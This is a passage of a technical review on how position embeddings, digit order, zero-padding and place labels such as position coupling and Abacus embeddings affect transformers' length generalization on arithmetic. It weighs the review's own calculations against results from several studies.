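At this cutoff, a share of 50 percent is too low for three broad blocks, because slow waves reproduce everything except the two sharp edges between them. So the component must also vary on a finer scale, within the numbers as well as between them. It still has more structure than a set of unrelated vectors.

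The length of the window also affects the comparison with GPT-2. In a text of 512 tokens, ten waves are a much smaller fraction of the total, so the same cutoff would give equally dissimilar position components a share of less than 2 percent. A high share is easier to reach in a short window, yet the addition model's share was still low. In this respect, the contrast with GPT-2 is larger than it appears from the two percentages.

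In other respects GPT-2 is a poor control. It is far larger than the addition model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and was trained on a large collection of web pages. The small NanoGPT trained on Shakespeare is a closer match. Its figure is 84 percent, and the gap between it and the addition model is 34 points, compared with 49 for GPT-2. The smaller gap is the better estimate of the difference between training on addition and training on text, although these two models also differ in more than their data.

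The model answered more than 99 percent of problems correctly at the trained lengths, even though the position component of its embeddings was fractured. If the breaks do any harm, it appears only at other lengths.

### Where the digits stood

Averaging embeddings by position requires sequences of the same length, but addition problems vary in length. The sum 38124+90517=128641 has 18 characters, which leaves 15 of the 33 positions to fill. The 2024 paper does not state how shorter problems were padded, or whether the digits of the answers were in plain or reversed order. Both choices affect what a position component means. The table shows three possible layouts for this sum, with the answer in plain order.

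| Layout | Plus sign at | Units digits at |
|---|---|---|
| Filler after the problem | 6 | 5, 11, 18 |
| Filler before the problem | 21 | 20, 26, 33 |
| Leading zeros in every number | 11 | 10, 21, 33 |

With leading zeros, the plus sign is at position 11 in every problem. The average embedding there is for a plus sign, while those on either side are for digits, so the symbol alone could produce a sharp edge in the Gram matrix. With filler after the problem instead, the edge should be softer. If the length of the first operand varies evenly from five to ten digits, the plus sign is equally likely to be at any position from 6 to 11, and the average at each of those positions mixes digits and plus signs. Fractures would be more surprising in that layout, and they would be stronger evidence about how the model processes the numbers.

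The layout also determines how unfamiliar a short problem is. If filler follows 7+5=12, the plus sign is at position 2, which always held a digit in training if the training problems had at least five digits. If filler precedes it, the plus sign is at position 29, which always belonged to the answer in training. If the numbers are padded with leading zeros, the units digits stay at positions 10 and 21, as in training, and only the number of zeros is new. A score of 32.6 percent on one-digit sums would be a much more serious failure with leading zeros, since the model would only have to do what it did in training at the same positions.

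Output order matters in a similar way. In a reversed answer, the units digit always comes right after the equals sign, while in a plain answer it gets farther from the equals sign as the number of digits grows. The 2023 model used the reversed order, but it differs from the 2024 model in too many other ways for us to assume that the 2024 model did too.

### Random tokens in place of text

In the 2023 version, Song and Zhong also approached the question through language. They compared normal text, text whose second half consisted of random tokens, and sequences made entirely of random tokens. The second condition is the most interesting for addition because it has a boundary at a fixed position, with predictable text before it and unpredictable tokens after it, but involves no arithmetic. An addition problem has a similar boundary at the equals sign, but there the random operands come before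 the boundary and the answer they determine comes after it.

This comparison is relevant to the broad claim that the position component reflects the statistics of the sequences as well as the design of the network. It is less useful for the narrower claim about input format, because random tokens remove grammar, topic and repetition all at once, whereas changing the format of a sum rearranges the same information. To test whether digit order or padding affects the position component, one would have to train addition models that differ only in digit order or only in padding, which Song and Zhong did not do systematically.

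### Smoothness as a possible bottleneck

Song and Zhong infer that the lack of smoothness is "likely an intrinsic bottleneck" for transformers on arithmetic. This fits their account of why language models are smooth. When the position component is smooth, a head that works at one position should work almost as well at the next. Without that smoothness, what the head has learned at one position may not help when a change in length shifts the digits to other positions.

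This explanation of the failure remains a hypothesis. The addition model had a broken position component and failed at new lengths, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other. Training on a narrow range of lengths could have produced both. A causal test would change only the smoothness of the position component, for example by penalizing abrupt changes in it during training, and check whether accuracy on short numbers rises. The rotary experiments come closest to such a test, but they changed the whole mechanism by which position enters the attention scores.

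The word "intrinsic" is harder to defend, because transformers can add numbers longer than those in training when given suitable position information. *Position Coupling* (2024) reports over 95 percent accuracy on additions of up to 200 digits after training on at most 30, with zero-padded input and reversed output. The method gives digits in the same place the same position label, which builds the structure of the task into the labels. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, extended this work to sums with more numbers than in training.

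These models may even be evidence against the link between smoothness and length generalization. When digits in the same place share a label, the sequence of position vectors at layer 0 restarts at each number. This creates an abrupt change along the string, much like the breaks in Song and Zhong's plots. If the Gram matrix of such a model still had these breaks in the deeper layers while the model handled 200-digit sums, then smoothness could not be a general requirement. Length generalization would instead depend on whether the breaks line up with the places of the digits.

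The addition experiments also do not measure how the position component changes over training. A learned position table starts as random vectors, whose low-frequency share would be close to 28 percent, the value for equally dissimilar positions. A share of 50 percent after 10,000 steps could mean that the position component had settled into an arrangement with breaks, or that it was still becoming smoother when training stopped. Measurements at several points in training would distinguish these cases and show whether the breaks appear before or after the model learns to add.

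The other is near-orthogonality. Song and Zhong report the cosines between position and context components for language models but not for the addition models, so we do not know whether the addition models keep position and content in separate directions. These cosines would also be less informative for addition than for text. The prompts 3812+98= and 8213+89= contain the same characters in a different order. In a model that adds a position vector to each token embedding, they have the same context component at layer 0, although their sums are 3910 and 8302. All the information about which digit is in which position is in the interaction component, so comparing position with that component would be a more useful test for addition.

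## Why the position component breaks and why new lengths fail

The symbol at a given position can have different roles in different addition problems. Position 5 holds the plus sign in 3812+98 but a units digit in 38124+90517. The model may therefore fail on short numbers because short problems put digits and symbols at positions where it never saw them in training. This would be a simpler explanation than Song and Zhong's hypothesis that a lack of smoothness limits the model.

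Song and Zhong did not work out how far this applies to their models, but it can be calculated from the lengths they give. The next two tables show the results, which are not measurements. The calculations assume that every problem starts at position 1, with any filler after it, and that each number of digits from 5 to 10 is equally likely.

### What each position held in training

| Position | Digit of the first operand | Plus sign | Digit of the second operand |
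|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | always | never | never |
| 6 | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | never |
| 8 | 3 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 4 in 6 |
| 11 | never | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |

Position 8 holds a digit of the first operand half the time, the plus sign one time in six and a digit of the second operand one time in three. When it holds a digit of the first operand, that digit is in the units place if the operand has eight digits, the tens place if it has nine and the hundreds place if it has ten. The position component at position 8 averages over all of these cases, so it cannot encode a digit's place in a particular problem, and that information has to come from the rest of the embedding.

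Mixing of this kind doesn't automatically produce breaks. In the table, each share changes by only a sixth from one position to the next, so an average over roles should change gradually too. The pattern would be sharper if both operands always had the same number of digits, which Song and Zhong's description leaves open. The equals sign would then appear only at the even positions from 12 to 22, one time in six at each. The averages could alternate from one position to the next, and such fast variation lowers the low-frequency share.

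So the mixing of roles could cause the breaks in some layouts but probably not in others, and we don't know which layout the model had. The mixing explains the failures on short numbers better than it explains the breaks.

### Short problems as untrained layouts

If the operands have $a$ and $b$ digits, the plus sign is at position $a+1$ and the equals sign at $a+b+2$. Digits with the same place value in the two operands are $b+1$ positions apart.

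| | Training, 5 to 10 digits | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign at | 6 to 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Equals sign at | 12 to 22 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Distance between matching digits | 6 to 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

None of the test values falls inside the training range. The model with absolute encoding had trained vectors for the equals sign and for positions 4, 6, 8 and 10, but in training the equals sign never appeared at those positions, and no answer began before position 13.

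Rotary encoding makes attention depend on distances, so moving the whole problem along the string would not matter, but the distances in short problems are also new to the model. To write the units digit of the answer first, the model has to look back from the equals sign to the units digit of the first operand. That digit is $b+2$ positions back, which is 7 to 12 positions in training and 3 to 6 in the tests. The rotary model did best on four-digit numbers, where the matching digits are only one position closer together than in the shortest training problems. This result fits the calculation, but one high score is weak evidence for it.

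Rotary encoding works well at new lengths when the model has to look back a fixed distance. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested this by training models to output, at every position, the token three positions earlier. After training on sequences of at most 16 tokens, a two-layer model with rotary encoding got every token right at length 48. With learned absolute encoding, accuracy fell to 37 percent, because the model remained accurate at the trained positions but dropped to chance beyond them.

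Addition has no such fixed distance. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) considers a single head that uses a relative encoding and attends by position alone. Such a head carries over exactly to longer sequences only if the distance at which it must attend settles on a single value at nearly all positions deep in the sequence. In addition, the distance to the first operand's units digit changes with the length of the second operand, so such a head would not meet this condition. Henry and colleagues describe ordinary RoPE as behaving like a lookup a fixed number of tokens back, and say it may even impair length generalization.

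Heads can also attend by content, which the theory leaves out. The units digit of the first operand always comes just before the plus sign, and the units digit of the second comes just before the equals sign. A model could learn to use these symbols to find the units digits at any length. Training on five to ten digits didn't require this, because memorizing a limited set of layouts was enough.

### Changing the layout but not the sums

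Shintani changed only the layout, whereas Song and Zhong's tests change the numbers and the layout together. He trained a one-layer model with four heads and 16-dimensional embeddings on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, each written with two digits. He then gave it the same sums with one more leading zero in every number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056. Averaged over five training runs, the share of completely correct answers fell from 92 percent to 0.08 percent.

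The model had seen every one of these sums, so a lack of arithmetic knowledge cannot explain the collapse. The comparison with Song and Zhong is less direct because the padded string is three characters longer, which puts part of the answer on positions for which the model had no trained vectors. Short problems do not have this difficulty. The experiment shows that a change of layout is enough to destroy accuracy, but it does not separate the effect of unfamiliar roles from that of untrained position vectors.

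Adding the longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on it to 44 percent. The training data now included the same 10,000 sums in that layout, so this gain isn't generalization. The change also reduced accuracy on the original layout to 59 percent, which suggests that the tiny model had little capacity to spare. The model still failed on every genuine three-digit sum with no carry into the hundreds.

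#### What else the training data left open

Shintani then added three-digit examples to target one type of error at a time, starting with errors in the hundreds digit. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The training data was therefore equally consistent with adding the hundreds column and with just copying the carry from the tens column.

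The model had learned something close to the shortcut. On test problems where the two rules disagree, it scored the shortcut's digit an average of 99 to 288 points higher than the correct digit before softmax. Training on targeted examples reversed the preference, putting the correct digit ahead by 30 to 110 points, but training on an equal amount of repeated data of the old kind did not. After the targeted training, the model got the top two digits right in 31 to 69 percent of three-digit problems, depending on the carries, but got the whole answer right in only 2.5 to 4.5 percent.

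The lower digits were now the main problem. Shintani compared several kinds of extra data. The most useful kind trained the model on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones, and it brought accuracy to 54 to 70 percent, compared with 31 to 42 percent for a control with the same amount of data. In a two-layer model with 32 entries per embedding, the same kind of data gave 72 to 75 percent. When the larger model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error in at least 95 percent of cases. A final set of examples aimed at the tens digit raised accuracy on sums above 999 from 66 to 82 percent, averaged over ten runs.

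An unfamiliar layout was therefore the first obstacle but not the only one. A model can find the right digits and still have learned a rule that works only for small numbers. Several different errors can produce the same score on new lengths, which limits what we can conclude from a single score such as those of Song and Zhong. Shintani analysed outputs, scores and attention in a very small model but did not measure the position component, so his study provides no direct evidence about smoothness.

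### Giving digits of the same place the same label

If the model has trouble finding digits of the same place, then supplying each digit's place should help. *Position Coupling* does this with absolute position vectors, replacing the position numbers with labels that several tokens can share.

For 3812+98=3910, the method pads the numbers with zeros and reverses the answer, which gives 3812+0098=01930. It then labels the digits by place:

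| Place | First operand | Second operand | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Tens | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Thousands | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Ten-thousands | | | 0 | 5 |

The plus and equals signs both get label 10. The starting label is random in training, so the same sum might use labels 45 to 50 the next time. This trains the vectors for high labels even though the training numbers are short. It also prevents the model from tying a label to one particular place, so only a match between labels is informative.

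A one-layer model with four heads could then add numbers far longer than those in training. The longest operands for which the median accuracy over eight runs stayed above 95 percent were:

| Digits in training | Longest operands added reliably |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 70 |
| 1 to 20 | 135 |
| 1 to 30 | 200 |

The last figure is as high as the test went, so the model's limit may be higher. A one-layer model trained on up to 160 digits also did well at 500.

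One comparison model used consecutive labels across the whole string, again from a random starting point. This also trained the vectors for high labels, but digits of the same place no longer shared a label. The model did not generalize well, so untrained position vectors cannot fully explain the failure at new lengths. Another model used a marker next to each digit to show its place, which made the input strings twice as long. It worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70.

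The same labels also helped rotary encoding. A 12-layer model with ordinary RoPE failed as soon as the numbers exceeded the 40 digits of its training data. When the rotation angles depended on the shared labels instead of the positions, the model generalized much better, to operands of up to 100 digits. This is close to a direct test of the distance explanation, because digits of the same place now have a distance of zero at every length. The test is imperfect because the second model's rotation angles were also multiplied by a random whole number from 1 to 5 during training.

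Shintani also tried a simplified version of shared labels, and it got none of the sums with extra zeros right. When he supplied the correct preceding characters, it correctly predicted 33 percent of the next characters, compared with 20 percent for ordinary positions. His model saw only one layout in training, which may explain why it failed where position coupling succeeded. If a thousands digit never appears in training and the labels always start at the same number, the thousands label has no trained vector. The model also doesn't need to learn that whether two labels match matters more than which labels they are. Varied lengths and random starting labels may therefore be as important as sharing the labels.

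### How two heads can add with shared labels

*Position Coupling* also proves that one layer with two heads is enough to add very long numbers. The proof builds the model by hand and shows exactly what the position vectors have to do.

Each label $k$ has a code $v_k$ of $P$ entries, all 1 or −1, which spells out the number $k-1$ in binary. Two codes satisfy

$$v_k \cdot v_l = P \ \text{ if } k = l, \qquad v_k \cdot v_l \le P-2 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

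Multiplying these products by a large number $M$ gives attention scores that are at least $2M$ higher for matching labels than for any others. After softmax, nearly all the weight goes to the matches.

Every token contains the code for its own label and the code for the label one higher. The first head uses these codes to collect the next two digits to add. It compares the first code of the current token with the second code of earlier tokens, so it attends to tokens whose label is one lower. At the equals sign, which has label 10, it attends to the 2 and the 8, which have label 9. It also always attends to a start marker with the value 0. The head gives each of the three a weight of one third, and multiplying the average by 3 gives 2+8+0=10.

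The second head computes the carry from tokens with the same label as the current one. Suppose the model has just written the tens digit of the answer, 1, and now needs the hundreds digit. The first head supplies 8+0=8. The second finds the three tens digits, which are 1 and 9 in the operands and 1 in the answer. The operand digits add up to 10, which is 9 more than the answer digit. This difference is 9 or 10 if there was a carry and 0 or −1 if there was not. Here there was a carry, so the feed-forward network produces 8+1=9.

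With $d$ entries per embedding, the construction can add numbers of up to $2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$ digits, which is more than a million digits for $d=57$. The paper also found a similar division of labour in a trained one-layer model with two heads, with one head attending to the two digits to be added and the other to the three that reveal a carry.

A model needs some information about the order of characters to add numbers. Without any position encoding, a one-layer model must give the same first digit for 3812+98= and 8213+89=, because the two prompts contain the same characters and both end in "=". The paper calculates that such a model can get at most 1 percent of four-digit sums right.

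The codes in this construction do not change smoothly from one label to the next. With $P=10$, label 512 corresponds to 0111111111 in binary and label 513 to 1000000000, so all ten entries change sign and the two labels have a cosine similarity of −1. Labels 1 and 513 differ in only one entry and have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A broken Gram matrix looks like this, with low similarity between some neighbours and high similarity between some distant labels. According to a footnote to the proof, other codes would also work if they had equal length and were easy to tell apart.

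This shows that a transformer does not need smoothness to add long numbers. Smoothness may still make the task easier to learn, because the hand-built model was never trained. The trained models learned their own position vectors, and the paper does not report how smooth those became.

### Counting from the start of each number

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* presents nearly the same idea under the name Abacus embeddings. The method reverses the operands as well as the answer and adds no zeros, so the example becomes 2183+89=0193. It then numbers the digits from 1 within each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4 for the first operand, 1, 2 for the second and 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer. Symbols get 0. Because the units digit comes first, counting from the start of a number gives each digit's place without requiring the number's length, which isn't yet available to a causal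 model.

Here too, the count begins in training at a random value between 1 and 100, which is the same for all numbers in a batch. The models had 16 layers and trained on numbers of up to 20 digits for a day on one graphics card. Their average accuracy on longer numbers, up to 100 digits, was 92.9 percent. It rose to 99.1 percent when the models reused some layers several times and received the original input again at each layer. The best models could add 120-digit numbers.

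Without the place labels, these changes to the architecture helped much less. The labels also improved a model with RoPE, which did poorly at new lengths without them. The experiments only covered models trained from scratch on algorithmic tasks, so they don't show how the labels would affect a model that also has to read ordinary text.

In a sorting task, Abacus embeddings helped models with longer numbers but not with longer lists. The models learned to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. On numbers of up to 30 digits, accuracy was 69 percent with Abacus embeddings and 55 percent with FIRE, a learned relative position encoding. On lists of up to 30 numbers, accuracy was 10 percent with Abacus and 21 percent with FIRE. The Abacus labels mark where a digit stands within its number but not which number it belongs to.

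### When the number of operands grows

Sums with many operands have the same problem. Cho and colleagues trained models on 2 to 10 operands of up to 10 digits each and tested them on up to 30 operands of up to 30 digits. Models given only place labels had near-zero accuracy outside the training range.

They made two changes. The model now wrote down a running total after each operand, with the digits reversed, so that 57+48+96=201 became

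057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The place label shows which digits to add, and a second label on each token shows which number the token belongs to. The second operand, 048, has the same second label as 750, the running total the model must add it to.

With both changes, a two-layer model with two heads per layer reached at least 90 percent median accuracy at every size tested, up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems required 1,023 correct tokens in a row. Running totals alone were not enough, since models that used them with FIRE or with no position encoding failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

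The attention patterns suggest why the model needed running totals as well as place labels. Without running totals, each digit of the answer depends on one digit from every operand. In a model with FIRE and no running totals, one head attended to all eleven relevant digits in sums of eleven numbers. With running totals, each step needs only two digits, however many operands there are. To generalize to new lengths, the model therefore has to find the right place, and the amount of information it combines in one step must also stay within the range it has learned to handle.

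The method also works for multiplication, using three labels per token and two stages of written working. After training on factors of up to 10 digits, models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55 percent. In both tasks, the researchers had to know the structure of the calculation in advance and write it into the labels.

### Learning to align digits from a related task

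A model can also learn to find matching digits at new lengths without special labels. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer models with ordinary RoPE on addition with up to 16 digits. Training on addition alone did not generalize to longer numbers. They then trained the same model on two related tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where carries occur. The model could now add numbers approaching 32 digits, although it had never seen a complete addition of that length. Training on longer subtraction problems had a similar effect.

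A control experiment shows that seeing the longer layout in training is not enough for the model to add longer numbers. An extra training task used the format of an addition problem at the greater length, but the model only had to copy the first operand. Its addition of longer numbers did not improve. The model has to practise combining the right digits in that layout, and copying one operand doesn't require it to match digits across the two.

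Internal measurements support this reading. Cai and colleagues compared one model's attention patterns on addition and subtraction at several points in training. They also removed individual heads to see how much each task depended on them. The more the two tasks relied on the same heads, the closer their accuracies were at longer lengths. This is a correlation, but it did not appear with the copying task.

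The effect was unreliable, since models that differed only in their random starting weights varied widely in how well they generalized, and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits fluctuated strongly during training. The effect also extended little beyond the lengths of the related tasks. Accuracy stayed low above 32 digits, so the model had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Still, the experiment shows that length generalization can improve without hand-made position labels, because the model used consecutive positions throughout and only its training tasks changed.

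Pretraining on text had a similar benefit. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, from different stages of its pretraining and trained each on addition. Later versions did better on numbers longer than those in the addition data. Pretrained language models tend to have smooth position components, so this result is compatible with Song and Zhong's hypothesis. But pretraining also changes much else, and Cai and colleagues did not measure smoothness.

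### Smoothness or access to place?

The successful interventions all make it easier for the model to find the digits or symbols that belong together. Shared labels do this directly, and training on related tasks gives the model practice at it. None of the interventions is designed to make the position component smoother, and shared labels even introduce jumps along the string.

Abrupt position information has also worked outside decimal addition. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a small transformer for nested expressions such as ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)). Its position encoding counts opening and closing parentheses to find the most deeply nested parts, here (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0), and marks their tokens with a 1 and all others with a 0. The model evaluates the marked parts, replaces them with their values and repeats the process. After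 training only on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, it was always correct on deeper and longer ones. The same design worked perfectly for modular arithmetic and for ListOps, a test with nested operations on lists of digits.

The position signal in this model jumps between 0 and 1 but still generalizes perfectly, because the jumps fall at the boundaries that matter for the calculation. This relies on an unusual architecture and an input format in which parentheses mark the whole structure. A sum such as 3812+98 has no parentheses to show which digits belong together.

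The evidence therefore favours access to each digit's place over smoothness as the explanation for success at new lengths. Song and Zhong's hypothesis could still hold in a narrower form, with smoothness along the labels rather than along the string. In a trained model with shared labels, the vectors might jump at the start of each number but change gradually from units to tens to hundreds. That could help a head that has learned to add one column add the next.

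To find out, one could train a model with shared labels and compute its Gram matrix twice, once with the embeddings averaged by position and once by label. If both matrices were broken and the model still added 200-digit numbers, smoothness would not matter even in the narrower sense. If only the matrix averaged by position were broken, the breaks would come from averaging over the wrong variable. Running the same comparison on Song and Zhong's addition model, with its digits grouped by place, would show whether its embeddings are more orderly than their broken matrix suggests.

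## How digit order, padding and separators change learning

Position coupling and Abacus embeddings change the position labels so that digits with the same place value get matching labels. Format changes keep the ordinary labels and move the digits. Reversing the answer, padding the numbers with zeros and putting spaces between digits each change what the model must compute to write a digit. Few of the format experiments examined embeddings.

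### Writing the units digit first

Lee and colleagues illustrate the case for reversed output with 128+367=495, where the model writes the answer as 594. It writes 5 because 8+7=15, then 9 because 2+6+1=9, then 4 because 1+3=4. Each step needs two operand digits and a carry. In plain order the model has to begin with the 4, which can depend on all six operand digits. For example, 138+361 is 499 but 138+367 is 505, so changing only a units digit can change the leading digit of the answer.

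A lemma shows that any algorithm that writes the highest digit first needs access to every operand digit from the start. Reversed output avoids this, but the carry doesn't appear in the string 594, so the model still has to infer it. After writing the 5, it can compare that digit with the 8 and 7 it added. If the 5 is smaller than both, the sum was at least 10 and there is a carry.

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. With 10,000 training examples, it answered 87 percent of new problems correctly in plain format and 99.97 percent in reversed format. Most of the reversed model's improvement came between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. When the maximum length rose to five, seven and ten digits, the model needed more and more examples in plain format but roughly the same number in reversed format.

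They also tested how much the models rely on answer digits already written, by filling in the first two incorrectly and letting the model predict the third. With random wrong digits, the plain model was right 50 percent of the time and the reversed model 81 percent. In plain order, the third digit is the units digit, which depends only on the operands' units digits, so the wrong digits should have made no difference. The drop to 50 percent shows that the plain model had learned a more complicated rule than it needed. The reversed model's answers were never off by more than one, as we would expect if it added the right two digits and sometimes got the carry wrong.

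However, reversing the digits did not give the model one rule for all places. When the training data contained no 5s in the units place, the reversed model solved only 66 percent of problems with a 5 there, compared with 77 percent for the plain model. The training data for both models had plenty of 5s in the tens and hundreds places, which could have helped a model that added digits the same way in every place.

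In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign before and after each reversed example but not around the plain examples. These markers may account for part of the gap between the formats, because earlier tests had shown that zero-padding improved both formats and that a single symbol could replace it. The advantage of reversed output also didn't extend to GPT-3, a pretrained model, which did worse with reversed output than with plain output after fine-tuning. All of these experiments measured accuracy and did not examine embeddings.

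### Learning the highest digit first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, obtained the opposite result with almost the same model. They trained NanoGPT to add four numbers below 1,000, as in 349+102+382+907=1740, and tracked the error in each digit of the answer. The model became accurate sooner with plain output than with reversed output. In both formats it learned the thousands digit first, followed by the hundreds, tens and units. The reversed format therefore required the model to start with the units digit, which it learned last.

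The model learned the digits in the same order with reversed operands, with other shufflings of the answer digits and at 100 million parameters. Fine-tuning the pretrained Pythia-1B on plain output also produced this order. With RoPE and reversed output, the model again learned from the highest digit down, but it had still not learned the units digit after two million steps. The order changed in one variant, where every token could attend in both directions over the text so far. The high digits still improved first, but the units digit later overtook the tens digit.

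This order is consistent with the lemma that the highest digit requires all the operand digits, because the lemma covers the worst case and a model can do well on average with much less. In a sum of two three-digit numbers, the units column affects the hundreds digit only if the tens digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in a tenth of random problems. A model that assumed the units column never carries would get the carry into the hundreds wrong in only 4.5 percent of problems. The units digit of the sum can't be approximated this way, because a model that ignores either operand's units digit can only guess.

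#### What a single digit reveals

Zhao and colleagues make this idea precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero if the two quantities are independent. Let $a_1, a_2, a_3$ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of one operand, and $e_0, e_1, e_2, e_3$ the thousands, hundreds, tens and units digits of the answer. Let $c_{i-1}$ be the carry out of column $i$. For uniformly random operands, they prove that

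$$I(a_1;e_0) > 0, \qquad I(a_i;e_j) = 0, \qquad I(a_i;e_i \mid c_{i-1}) > 0 \qquad (i,j = 1,2,3)$$

The first inequality holds because an operand in the 900s makes a large total more likely. The middle equation holds because the other three units digits are random. Suppose one operand ends in 9. The sum of the other three units digits is equally likely to end in any digit, and adding 9 keeps it that way, so knowing only the 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the answer.

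Knowing the carry makes each operand digit informative about the answer digit, because it narrows the range of the column's total. For example, if the units column produces no carry, its four digits add up to at most 9. A 9 in one operand then means the other three digits are 0 and the answer digit is 9.

Zhao and colleagues propose that training follows these signals. The model learns the thousands digit first, because single operand digits help to predict it. The thousands digit equals the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning to predict it gives the model information that makes the hundreds digit easier to learn. The same step repeats for the tens and the units.

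To test this, they estimated the same quantities from the model's output probabilities during training. Each time the training loss fell sharply, one more digit reached the level of mutual information found in the data. This only weakly supports the account, because a model that predicts a digit correctly will reproduce that digit's statistics however it learned to do so.

#### Replacing the highest digit with a random one

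For a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues replaced one digit of each training answer with a random digit and observed which of the other digits the model could still learn.

| Randomized digit | Reversed output | Plain output |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | fails on all lower digits | fails on all lower digits |
| Hundreds | fails on the units; tens error stays above 20% | learns the tens and units, about five times more slowly |
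| Tens | learns the units | – |
| Units | learns all higher digits | – |

The first row is most informative for reversed output. In that format the thousands digit comes last, so the causal mask hides it while the model generates the other three. A random value in that position can affect the other digits only through training, because the model uses the same weights to predict all four.

Random digits might also disturb training by adding noise. A control experiment avoided this noise by using correct answers and leaving the thousands digit out of the training loss. The error on the other three digits stayed near 90 percent, the rate for random guessing, throughout 800,000 steps. This shows that, in this setting, practice on the highest digit helped the model learn the lower ones.

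The third row fits the account less neatly. If the model needed each digit to learn the one below it, a random tens digit should have prevented it from learning the units digit. The dependence therefore isn't a strict chain, and it is strongest for the highest digits. Zhao and colleagues studied only outputs, so how their models represent carries remains unknown.

#### Evidence from sums of two numbers

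Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, saw a similar start in a smaller model that added two numbers of up to four digits with reversed output. Its loss stayed nearly flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly. Before the drop, the model already predicted the highest digit, which is the final carry and always 0 or 1.

Gopalani and Hu also found that embeddings at different output positions pointed in nearly the same direction during the plateau and separated as accuracy improved. Their cosine similarities can't be compared directly with Song and Zhong's Gram matrix, because Gopalani and Hu did not subtract the overall mean. A large mean shared by all positions could also make the embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

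To find out what slowed the model's learning, researchers intervened in a simpler task, where the model adds neighbouring numbers in a list. Multiplying the attention to the correct inputs by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and reducing it prolonged the plateau. Starting with a trained model's attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting with its feed-forward network did not. The model was slow to learn which inputs to attend to, which agrees with evidence that access to matching digits limits length generalization.

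Results from other studies of two-number addition are less uniform. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), the loss for the highest operand place started and stayed below the loss for the middle places, but the units digit reached the lowest loss of all soon after the model learned to compute it. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), one appendix describes the models as learning the high digits first, but another describes them as learning the top two places last.

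#### Can both results be right?

The two main studies used nearly identical models with absolute position encoding, so the architecture is unlikely to explain why one favours reversed output and the other plain output. The tasks and the training data differed more:

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | two | four |
| Training examples | up to 10,000 | 1 million |
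| Choice of problems | balanced by length and number of carries | uniformly random |
| Extra markers | around reversed examples only | none in either format |
| Basis of comparison | accuracy for a given amount of data | error at each training step |

The results do not directly contradict each other, because a model can learn the highest digit first and still need fewer examples with reversed output. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on two operands and found the same learning order in both formats, so this order does not require four operands.

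The number of operands could still affect which format the model learns faster. With four operands, knowing any three digits in the units column leaves the last digit of the answer completely uncertain. The model can't predict that digit better than chance until it combines all four, and with reversed output it has to do so at the first step. With two operands, it needs to combine only two digits.

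Plain output has an advantage of its own here, because the model can infer the carry from the digits it has already written. In 349+102+382+907=1740, the hundreds digits add up to 16 and the answer begins with 17. The carry from the tens column must therefore be 1, which means that the tens column totals between 10 and 19. The plain model can use this information when it writes the tens digit, whereas the reversed model doesn't have it yet.

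The choice of problems may matter too. The zero mutual information between single digits depends on an exact balance between columns with and without a carry. Lee and colleagues gave equal weight to problems with zero, one, two and three carries, which changes that balance and could make single digits informative from the start. These explanations are untested, but an experiment could test them by varying the number of operands and the choice of problems separately in both formats.

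### Padding numbers with zeros

Padding numbers with leading zeros keeps each place at a fixed position. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tested this, together with reversed output, on multiplication in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 300,000 products, with factors of one to five digits. One of their examples is 73866\*1001#73939866 in plain format, where # stands for the equals sign. Padding changes it to 73866\*01001#0073939866, and reversing the padded answer gives 6689393700.

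The table gives the percentage of correct products, based on 100 test problems for each size:

| Digits in the two factors | Plain | Reversed | Padded | Padded and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 × 3 | 67 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| 4 × 4 | 8 | 28 | 73 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 | 1 | 2 | 59 | 100 |

Reversal alone was enough for three-digit factors but hardly helped with five-digit ones. Padding alone helped more with the larger factors, but the model's answers for them were still unreliable. With both, the model solved every test problem, which suggests that reversal and padding remove different difficulties. Reversal makes the first digits the model writes easier to calculate. Without padding, the multiplication sign and the digits after it move whenever the first factor changes length, so the model also has to find the digits before it can multiply them.

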